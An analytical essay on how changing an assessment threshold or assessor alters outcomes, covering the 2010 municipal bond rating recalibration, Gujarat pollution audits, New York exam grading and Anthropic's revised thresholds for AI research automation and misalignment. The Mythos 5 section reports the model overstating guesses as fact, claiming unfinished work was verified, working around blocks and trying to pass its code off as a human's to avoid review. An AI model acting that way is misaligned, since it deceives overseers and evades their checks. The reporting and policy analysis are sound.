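Municipal borrowers rarely default, largely because they can raise taxes. Among bonds that Moody's rated investment grade, the cumulative default rate through 2007 was 0.07% for municipal bonds and 2.1% for corporate bonds, according to The Bond Buyer's *Fitch Will Revise Its Municipal Credit Ratings in April*. A Moody's executive told a congressional committee in 2008 that most municipal bonds would fall into the top two categories if they were rated on the same scale as corporate bonds (the hearing is described in *Moody's caves on muni bond ratings*). The separate municipal scale suited cautious investors, who worried about financial stress as well as default because stress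 could lower the value of their bonds. But Barney Frank, the committee's chairman, objected that the stricter standard for municipal bonds cost local governments billions in higher interest or bond insurance premiums.

Both agencies were considering a common scale by 2008. Fitch shelved its plan because it did not want to raise grades wholesale while a severe recession was weakening borrowers. By 2010 more investors were buying both municipal and corporate bonds and wanted to compare them. Public finances were still in poor shape, and Governing's *A Facelift for Muni Bonds* (2010) called the coming rise in grades "the financial paradox of the year".

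### A published conversion table

Moody's (2010) planned to convert about 70,000 ratings, covering nearly 18,000 combinations of borrower and type of bond, over four weeks beginning in mid-April. Senior analysts first compared a few representative municipal borrowers with companies, banks and foreign governments, then used those comparisons to write conversion rules for all the other borrowers. Ratings on general obligation bonds, which a state or local government backs with its full faith and credit, rose about two notches on average.

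| Old municipal grade | New global grade | Notches gained |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | Aaa | 0 |
| Aa1 | Aaa or Aa1 | 0 or 1 |
| Aa2 | Aa1 | 1 |
| Aa3 | Aa2 | 1 |
| A1 | Aa2 | 2 |
| A2 | Aa3 | 2 |
| A3 | A1 | 2 |
| Baa1 | A1 | 3 |
| Baa2 | A2 | 3 |
| Baa3 | A3 or Baa1 | 2 or 3 |
| Ba1 and below | Unchanged | 0 |

Moody's raised most bonds that depend on a particular tax, such as a hotel tax, by one notch. It left bonds for housing, private universities and nonprofit hospitals unchanged because it considered their grades already in line with the global scale. Fitch raised state and local general obligation bonds rated A+ or higher by one notch and those rated between BBB− and A by two. According to Foley & Lardner's *Municipal Securities Issuers May Need to File Material Event Notices* (2010), Fitch converted the states on April 5 and scheduled the rest for April 30. S&P changed nothing, saying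 it had always used a single scale.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions About The Recalibration Of U.S. Municipal Ratings* (2010), Moody's explained that its opinions were "being translated from one rating scale to another" and that nobody should consider the new grades upgrades. It left the new grades out of its quarterly count of upgrades and marked them "change in scale" in each bond's rating history. It also planned to publish weekly lists of old and new grades side by side, and anyone could check a new grade against the table.

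The 2010 change was almost entirely mechanical relabeling, with two small exceptions. Where the table allowed two outcomes, Moody's had to consider the borrower's outlook or review the borrower individually. Moody's also acknowledged that the grades now measured expected loss instead of distance to distress, so its analysts had to judge how the two scales lined up. They made that judgment for whole classes of borrowers, without re-examining each city's budget.

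The conversion also discarded some information. Cities previously rated Aa3 or A1 all became Aa2, and those rated A3 or Baa1 all became A1. Ashton Goodfield, head of municipal trading at DWS Investments, warned in The Bond Buyer that small investors would find it harder to tell strong borrowers from weaker ones.

### Cheaper borrowing for the same cities

If investors had simply applied the table, a city whose rating went from Baa1 to A1 would have kept paying what Baa1 cities paid before the change, and the new scale would not have affected anyone's borrowing costs.

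Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, found that investors did respond. They compared the yields (the annual return a buyer earns at the current price) of bonds that Moody's had moved up with those of bonds it had left alone. Houben (2019), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)*, reports that the moved bonds gained value around the conversion dates and that yields fell most where the move was largest. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that changes in the borrowers' finances explained the gains. Trading in the moved bonds became slightly easier for about 90 days, but not by enough to explain the gains. Beatty and colleagues cite the study's conservative estimate that the lower grades on the old scale had cost municipalities an extra $1 billion in interest.

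Adelino and colleagues studied the effects on local economies. Their 2015 draft covers new bonds sold between April 2007 and March 2013, three years on either side of the change, and compares municipalities that had at least one bond whose rating moved with those that had none. For jobs and wages, it compares counties by the share of their municipal borrowers whose ratings moved up. S&P's grades provided a check, since they should have diverged if one group's finances had improved more than the other's, but they did not.

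| After the change, moved group compared with the others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Yield on new bonds, same borrowers before and after | about 0.10 points lower |
| Size of each new bond issue, same borrowers | 11% larger |
| Yield on new bonds, county average | 0.32 to 0.42 points lower |
| Total value of new bonds in the county | 22% higher |
| Local government jobs | about 6% more |
| Private jobs | about 3% more |
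| Total wages and salaries | about 10% more |

On an average bond issue of $4.5 million, a yield 0.10 percentage points lower saves about $4,500 a year. That figure is more reliable than the county average, which can also change when different borrowers issue bonds. Fitch was changing the ratings of many of the same borrowers in the same weeks, so the estimates probably combine the effects of both agencies' changes.

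The figures for the wider economy are harder to believe. Private jobs far outnumber local government jobs, so total employment rose by a little over 3% relative to other counties. For total wages to rise by 10%, pay per job would have had to grow by more than 6%, which is a lot to expect from slightly cheaper municipal borrowing. The private jobs estimate also falls to about 1% when only municipalities rated by Moody's are compared. Still, the two groups of counties followed similar trends in the two years before the change, and new jobs were concentrated in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, which depend on local spending. The new grades therefore probably led some governments to borrow and hire more, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90,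 and that a job cost $20,000 a year.

*The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads* (Kriz and Xiao, 2017) seems to contradict all this. Kriz and Xiao tested the agencies' claim that the change would not affect yields, and found that the gap between municipal and risk-free bond yields grew by about 0.15 points in the Aaa, Aa and A categories. But they tracked categories, whose membership had just changed, so the Will Rogers effect may explain much of the increase. Bonds that moved from A to Aa could raise the average yield of both categories, because they typically yielded more than the old Aa bonds and less than the A bonds left behind. To learn whether investors responded, researchers have to follow the same bonds or borrowers across the change, as the other two studies did.

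### Rules about letters, and readers who trust them

One reason investors could have paid more for the same bond is that many rules refer to the letter grade. Some mutual funds are not allowed to buy bonds below a certain grade, and banks and insurers need less capital for bonds with higher grades. A fund manager who knew that a city was no safer could still buy its bonds for the first time once the grade changed. Foley & Lardner pointed out a minor example in the bond contracts. Borrowers had typically promised to notify investors of any important rating change, so their lawyers had to consider whether a change that expressed no new opinion required formal notice.

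The second possible reason is that investors took the letter grade as information about risk. Small investors do most of the buying in this market, and Goodfield suspected that some of them did not know that cities and companies were rated on different scales. An investor who saw a bond go from Baa1 to A1 might conclude that it had become safer.

The evidence favors the second explanation. The rules bind institutions, but Cornaggia and colleagues found that yields fell more for bonds that small investors were more likely to hold. Yields also fell more for governments that published little about their finances, where investors have few alternatives to the grade. According to Houben, the study found only limited support for regulation as the source of the demand. Rules may still have had some effect, since Adelino and colleagues, describing a 2014 version of the same study, attributed the result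 to both better information and lower costs of complying with rules.

Municipal bonds had defaulted far less often than corporate bonds with the same grade, so investors who read a city's A as a company's A had been overestimating the risk. Trusting the new letter could still be reasonable for them, because it reflected that risk more accurately. But *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* (2021) argues that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and had published the conversion rules before applying them. By the conversion dates, most of the new grades contained almost no news. Investors who used the available information should have bought earlier, so the paper interprets the reaction as a fixation on the letters themselves.

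The timing, together with the stronger response among small investors, suggests that many buyers reacted to the letter without asking how it had been produced. The timing alone isn't enough to show this, because a fund that may not buy below a certain grade also has to wait for the official change. *Rating labels and style investing* (2021) also found that the new labels changed which bonds rose and fell together, as one would expect if investors traded whole rating categories at a time.

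A clear announcement therefore may not keep a revised threshold from affecting behavior. Moody's published its reasons, its conversion table and both sets of grades, and people still treated the relabeled bonds differently. A change in behavior after a revision is also poor evidence that the assessors rejudged anything. Lenders charged many cities less in 2010, although the agencies' opinion of those cities hadn't changed.

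### Officials, voters and the agencies' own fees

Some public officials took credit for the new grades. On April 5, 2010, Iowa's treasurer, Michael Fitzgerald, announced that Fitch had raised the state to AAA. "It says a great deal about our economy and financial management," Fitzgerald said in a press release that River Cities' Reader (2010) carried. The same release attributed the new grade to Fitch's change of scale. Iowa's existing AAA rating from S&P was better evidence for his claim, because S&P had not changed its scale.

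Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?*, compared neighboring counties and found that incumbent parties gained votes after local bond ratings rose. They attribute the gain partly to extra borrowing and partly to voters' better opinion of the politicians in office. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* found that municipalities whose ratings rose published less financial information afterward. Investors may have asked for less because they saw less risk, but this left them with less information for checking the ratings.

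The agencies also benefited. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, and the amounts are public only in Texas and California. Using those records, Beatty and colleagues found that Moody's and Fitch collected higher fees and gained market share after the change. This shows that an agency can profit from giving higher grades even when it tells everyone that the borrowers are no safer. It doesn't show that either agency changed its scale for the money, and Congress had been pressing both to make the change.

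## Changing who pays or who scores while the threshold stays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, as cities pay the agencies that grade their bonds. In 2009, an experiment assigned auditors to some of the factories but left the legal limits on pollution unchanged. New York kept the pass mark on its high school exams in 2011 and 2012 but changed the grading rules and then moved the grading out of students' own schools. Mechanical relabeling was impossible because the thresholds stayed fixed, so any change in the labels had to come from what assessors believed or reported, or from what the factories and students did. The FAA made a similar change when it introduced penalty-free reporting by air traffic controllers, but it did so without a comparison group.

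### Pollution readings in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings. Bad readings can lead to a fine or closure, so factories looked for auditors who would report good ones. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

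In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied all 473 factories in two industrial regions that seemed to need this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, they put a random half under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

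Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of factories that were still choosing their own auditors. The estimates imply roughly these shares for all pollutants together:

| Share of readings | Factory chose auditor: reported | Factory chose auditor: re-measured | Auditor assigned: reported | Auditor assigned: re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
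| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as legal under the old rules and about 5 under the new ones. The new rules also halved the bunching of readings just under the limit.

The engineers' readings don't cluster under the limit, which rules out the possibilities that factories cleaned up just enough to pass or that the regulator set a limit most of them could barely meet. For airborne particles, the engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made clean factories look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. This goes beyond strategic relabeling, because many of these auditors probably never formed an estimate to misreport.

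The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules. Over the two years, the same firm reported a reading within the legal limit 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new rules. A comparison with the engineers' readings within the same firms gives a result in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

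The factories also responded to the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

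This was the change in conduct a regulator hopes for, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points from 57.3%, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear, made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported truthfully.

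J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in the assignments. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives no figures on the accuracy of the statewide audits. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects could fade if auditors began to collude with the people who check them.

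### Exam scores in New York

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents exams, are scored from 0 to 100. Students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, while 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school graded the exams, though not always the student's own teacher.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks of 55 and 65, and used it to estimate how many exams would have received each score near those marks if graders had ignored them. Compared with this estimate, too few exams fell just short and too many were at or just above the pass marks. They estimated that teachers raised about 44% of borderline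 exams, or 6% of all exams, to a pass. The practice was common throughout the city's high schools. Tests for younger students, which the state graded centrally, showed no such pattern.

The bunching also changed when the consequences of reaching each score changed. As the state phased out the lesser diploma, the cluster at 55 shrank and the one at 65 grew.

Some of the raised scores could have been honest corrections, because the rules required a second grading of math and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. But the rules sent only near-failures back for regrading, much as the loan officers at the European bank rechecked only rejected applications, so regrading would mostly uncover errors that had hurt the student. In math and science, where graders could add single points, nearly all the surplus exams landed exactly on 55 or 65, which suggests that graders were aiming for those scores.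 Teachers also raised scores in English and history, where the rules required no second grading.

Teachers do not seem to have raised scores for money or to protect their schools. They raised 60% of borderline exams in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city systems judged schools by their results, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, when both systems were in place. In an experiment that paid staff bonuses if their school met its targets, the rate was 41% in schools that could earn the bonus and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think the likeliest motive was a wish to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. If so, consequences for someone else can distort a label, provided the assessor cares about that person. Doctors who move a patient up a transplant list may have a similar motive.

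In February 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice. In May the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that scored just below passing. The city then piloted central grading sites, where teachers from other schools graded the exams. In June 2012, 164 of the city's 330 high schools took part, and a year later all of them used central grading.

| Estimated share of borderline exams raised to 65 | Pilot schools | Other schools |
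|---|---|---|
| June 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| June 2011, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| June 2012, pilot exams graded centrally | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| June 2013, all exams graded centrally | about 0% | about 0% |

Honest grading had mixed effects on students. Dee and colleagues estimate that raising a borderline student's score to a pass increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though the second estimate is much less certain. After the reforms, many students who failed went back, studied and passed, and some then took harder courses they would otherwise have skipped.

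### Which part of each reform did the work

The Gujarat experiment tested its changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to try each part separately, so it can't show whether the auditors became more honest because the factory no longer chose them, because it no longer paid them, or because engineers might check their work. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but all of these factories became subject to it at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. The checks may also have mattered, since auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if engineers had recently re-measured one of their other clients. Higher pay alone probably did little, because audit firms that worked under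 both sets of rules had the extra income in both cases, yet their reports differed between the two groups.

In New York, the ban on re-scoring came three months after the newspaper story, so embarrassment may have contributed as much as the ban to the large drop in manipulation in 2011. The 2012 results are easier to interpret. Both groups of schools had been through the scandal and were under the ban, but only the pilot schools sent their exams elsewhere for grading, and the remaining manipulation disappeared only at those schools. The city didn't choose the pilot schools at random, but their students had earlier test scores similar to those of students at the other schools. Moving the grading therefore probably ended the manipulation that remained after the ban. It isn't clear whether moving it would have been enough without the ban, or whether it worked because the new graders didn't know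 the students, had no loyalty to the school, or worked among strangers.

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the choice of assessor. Mayors used to choose the outside auditors who review their municipalities' budgets. After December 2012, each municipality's next auditor was chosen by lottery when the previous one's term ended, while the rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared 5,603 municipalities as they switched to the lottery over the next three years. After the switch, net surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

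Even this lottery changed several things at once. It brought in new auditors and separated them from the mayors they knew. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited; fewer than 1% did afterward. The lottery also ended auditors' hope of reappointment, which had given them a reason to please the mayor. Vannutelli finds signs that all of these changes mattered. But the study measures the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. The auditors also advise on budgets, so some of the improvement could have come from better advice.

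Closer monitoring can also work without a change of assessor. Dee and colleagues cite a study by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut of Romania's final school exam, where the authorities installed cameras. Fraud fell, but poor students' access to college also fell.

### Judgments with no true value to check

The Gujarat bonus is harder to copy than central grading, because an accuracy bonus requires something to compare the assessor's answer with. In Gujarat, engineers could go back to the same chimney within days. If the only comparison is a second opinion, the bonus rewards agreement, even when both assessors are wrong. Central grading doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. An essay has no true score, but Dee and colleagues could still define a fair one as the average score from graders who follow the instructions and know nothing about the student, and central grading comes close to that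 standard.

Judging whether an AI model gives "meaningful help" to someone building a weapon is more like a psychologist's assessment of an offender than a chimney reading. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. Experts' scores on these scales normally differ by only a few points, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, which adds that not every participant showed the bias. Because both groups read the same files, the researchers could detect the bias without establishing which scores were right.

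In real trials, lawyers can also pick experts who already lean their way, so court records can't show whether an expert was partial before being hired or became so afterward. In the experiment, the researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the lawyers' choices can't explain the gap.

The experts may well have believed their own scores. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) found that ties to an interested party influenced people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. After the forensic experiment, the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with others'. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still tended to think that other kinds of experts, rather than themselves, were at risk of bias.

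This limits what we can learn from Gujarat. An audit firm that reports honestly at one factory and falsely at another can evidently tell the truth when it has an incentive to. A sincere but biased expert already reports their best estimate, so rewarding candor would do little. Choosing an expert with no tie to either side, or hiding which answer the client wants, should help more.

An outsider may also know less about the case. Vannutelli points out that budget audits leave more to the auditor's discretion than pollution audits do, which sharpens the trade-off between bias and knowledge. In Italy, the improvement came mainly in places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, so the benefit of distance seems to have outweighed any loss of local knowledge. But Italian auditors share a profession and accounting rules that they can apply in any town. Outside assessors of a new AI model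 have much less common professional practice to rely on, and may need the laboratory's staff to explain what its tests mean.

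## Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a threshold for AI models that can do a researcher's work, and by July 2026 it had worded that threshold in five different ways. The company worries that such models could speed up AI development so much that nobody can assess the risks in time. It also worries that a model that does much of a laboratory's research has many chances to sabotage it.

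### Five wordings in 21 months

In October 2024, Anthropic set a single threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gains from more computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split these criteria into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both levels and introduced two new thresholds, one for automated research and one for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

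| In force from | A model crosses if it can | What Anthropic then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerate scaling | Protect the model from theft by non-state attackers, and probably by states; make a strong case about the risk of misaligned goals |
| March 2025, AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Protect it from non-state attackers; show that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low |
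| March 2025, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate scaling | Protect it from states, at least; probably make the same kind of case |
| February 2026, misalignment | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk in a regular report |
| February 2026, automated research | Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test models for misalignment, and publish reports with outside review |

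Anthropic had already lightened the obligations in 2025. In the 2024 text, it expected to require protection against state attackers for either ability, though especially for dramatic acceleration. After the split, a model that could only replace an entry-level researcher no longer needed that protection.

Version 3.0 said a model would cross the automated-research threshold when it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in AI's abilities or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that it meant the first. The two can differ because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

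Under version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic's threshold would be crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also be crossed if AI progress were twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, in a way that could lead to further acceleration. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

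Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, made the threshold harder to meet by the second route. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly to research. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas the April text required only that it be possible.

Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year in that fastest period. Without AI's help, progress would now slow to 5 points a year, but AI keeps it at 10. This could count as crossing the threshold under the April wording, because 10 is twice 5, but not under the July wording, which requires a rate of 20. The label changes even though everyone's estimate of the models stays the same. Anthropic says it made the change because a steady rate gives little reason to expect acceleration, and the threshold is meant to capture the start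 of a runaway process. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What a crossing cost

Before version 3.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it then could not put the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures in place, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete it, depending on which safeguard was missing. It had also promised to pause training of comparable or stronger models until its security was adequate. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions only rarely.

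Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. It put the demand for a strong argument that a model is safe in the recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the release, acknowledges the move away from "hard commitments" but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

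Anthropic still has some duty to delay. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has a clear lead, the company must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until its own measures match theirs. It has no such duty under the misalignment threshold.

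The rule and the stakes therefore changed together, as they did in Medicare's 1988 reform. A difference between Anthropic's labels before and after February 2026 could come from either change or from the models.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made its last major decision under the old wording in the same month. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the model did not cross AI R&D-4, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Most of the automated tests could no longer help settle the question. In one, which asks a model to make a piece of software run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup, exceeding the test's highest mark of 300-fold, which was meant to represent 40 hours of expert work. It used experimental supporting software that more than doubled its usual performance, so better tools might bring out further abilities.

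Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools and supporting software, was more likely than not to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This test was stricter than the threshold in one respect, because it counted near-future improvements. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but recognized that people with less experience of a model may judge it less well.

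Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Several of the five who considered it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

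In the follow-ups, people could therefore correct a misunderstanding of the threshold without changing their opinion of the model, or they could rejudge the model and become more pessimistic about it. Anthropic does not say how many did each. If it was looking only for answers that pointed to a crossing, it had no reason to contact the other 11, but some of them could have misread the question too. New York's exam rules had the same flaw when only near-failures were graded a second time.

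Declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required little more of Anthropic right away, because it had already done most of what the threshold called for. The model had the required security. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, so that complying with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments." It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. A formal crossing would still have made the next level more pressing, because Anthropic would have had to show that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, which required protection against states.

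### METR's review of the survey

The survey was also the main evidence on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups, which were not public.

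One of the five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that "0 of 16" was therefore inaccurate and that the correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one non-answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

The answer "unlikely" was also vague. The lowest option on the form covered any chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 15 believed the chance was 40% or zero. A 40% chance that a model can replace entry-level researchers would not be reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

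METR thought the wording might also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level that crossing the threshold would trigger, and its opening line said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. People might also feel more pressure to play down a risk in a direct conversation than on a form. But METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems. It found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

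It took the missing low options and two other problems more seriously. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

This second objection became more important because the threshold had changed. Anthropic had written the survey to find out whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but the threshold in version 3.0 covered whole teams of top researchers. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace all the senior ones, so the survey was still useful for that part of the threshold, but it was less useful for judging dramatic acceleration. The 16 employees' median estimate was that Opus 4.6 raised their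 productivity by 100%. If the February wording had meant doubling researchers' productivity, that estimate would have put the model roughly at the threshold. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. The original wording referred to progress, not productivity, so this was probably a clarification rather than a retreat.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, a right METR hopes to limit in future, but Anthropic removed nothing. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 was therefore probably correct, even though the survey could not establish it.

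### A different question for Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic for the first time assessed a stronger public release under the new kind of threshold without relying on an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 explains that for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the company could cite an earlier, more capable model that had not crossed the threshold. Mythos 5 was more capable than all of them, so Anthropic had to assess it afresh. It concluded that the model did not cross the automated-research threshold.

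By then, recent models had passed the highest human marks on all but one of the automated tests, and Anthropic no longer relied on them. Its main evidence was that staff had used Mythos 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". It also had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version for mistakes. In 41 of them the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case the model tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review.

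Anthropic published examples of these failures to support its conclusion. They are good evidence that the model still makes mistakes a competent researcher would not, but they can't show how much of a researcher's work the model could do.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic used an index that combines many tests into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had jumped above the long-term trend, and Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. Anthropic interpreted this as one upward shift followed by ordinary progress, since compounding acceleration should have pushed the newer model further above the trend. That interpretation is reasonable, but the margin of error for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the index could miss a modest acceleration. Anthropic said its internal measures also showed no lasting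 doubling of progress, but it withheld most of them for competitive reasons.

METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

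In February, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. Four months later it had a much stronger model, Mythos 5, but its policy no longer required it to say whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's work. The mistakes in the 886 uses suggest that Anthropic might still have said no. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold or whether the February forecast came true.

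### A wider label with lighter duties

The misalignment threshold moved in the other direction. A footnote in the Mythos 5 system card describes it as "similar in spirit" to AI R&D-4 but revised to fit the danger better, and adds that "it would include several past models", which it does not name. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as covered too.

The threshold is easier to meet under the new wording because a model no longer has to do everything an entry-level researcher does. A model now qualifies if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate" ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. There is no sign in the footnote that anyone re-examined the past models, so extending the label to them is mechanical relabeling.

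Applying this label also adds very little to Anthropic's obligations. The company has to describe the risk in its Risk Reports, but the policy already requires those reports every three to six months, and they must cover misalignment whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Under AI R&D-4, by contrast, the company had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

If a company applies a label more readily after the duties attached to it are reduced, the old duties may have discouraged it from using the label. Williams and Freund reported that Anthropic itself had acknowledged such an incentive. The FAA hoped for a similar effect when it reduced the penalties for reporting air traffic errors. But Anthropic's new wording would have covered more models even if the duties had stayed the same. Anthropic changed the wording and the duties in the same document, so the footnote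 is not enough to tell whether it would have defined the threshold this broadly if a crossing could still halt training.

The wider label may make Anthropic more open about the danger from models it would once have described as below the threshold. The label is not evidence that those models have better safeguards, because it no longer requires any beyond those the company would have anyway.

### From "very low" to "low"

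In August 2026, Anthropic revised its judgment of misalignment risk without changing the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's second Risk Report raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The July revision of the policy had not changed the misalignment threshold, so this looks like rejudging prompted by evidence.

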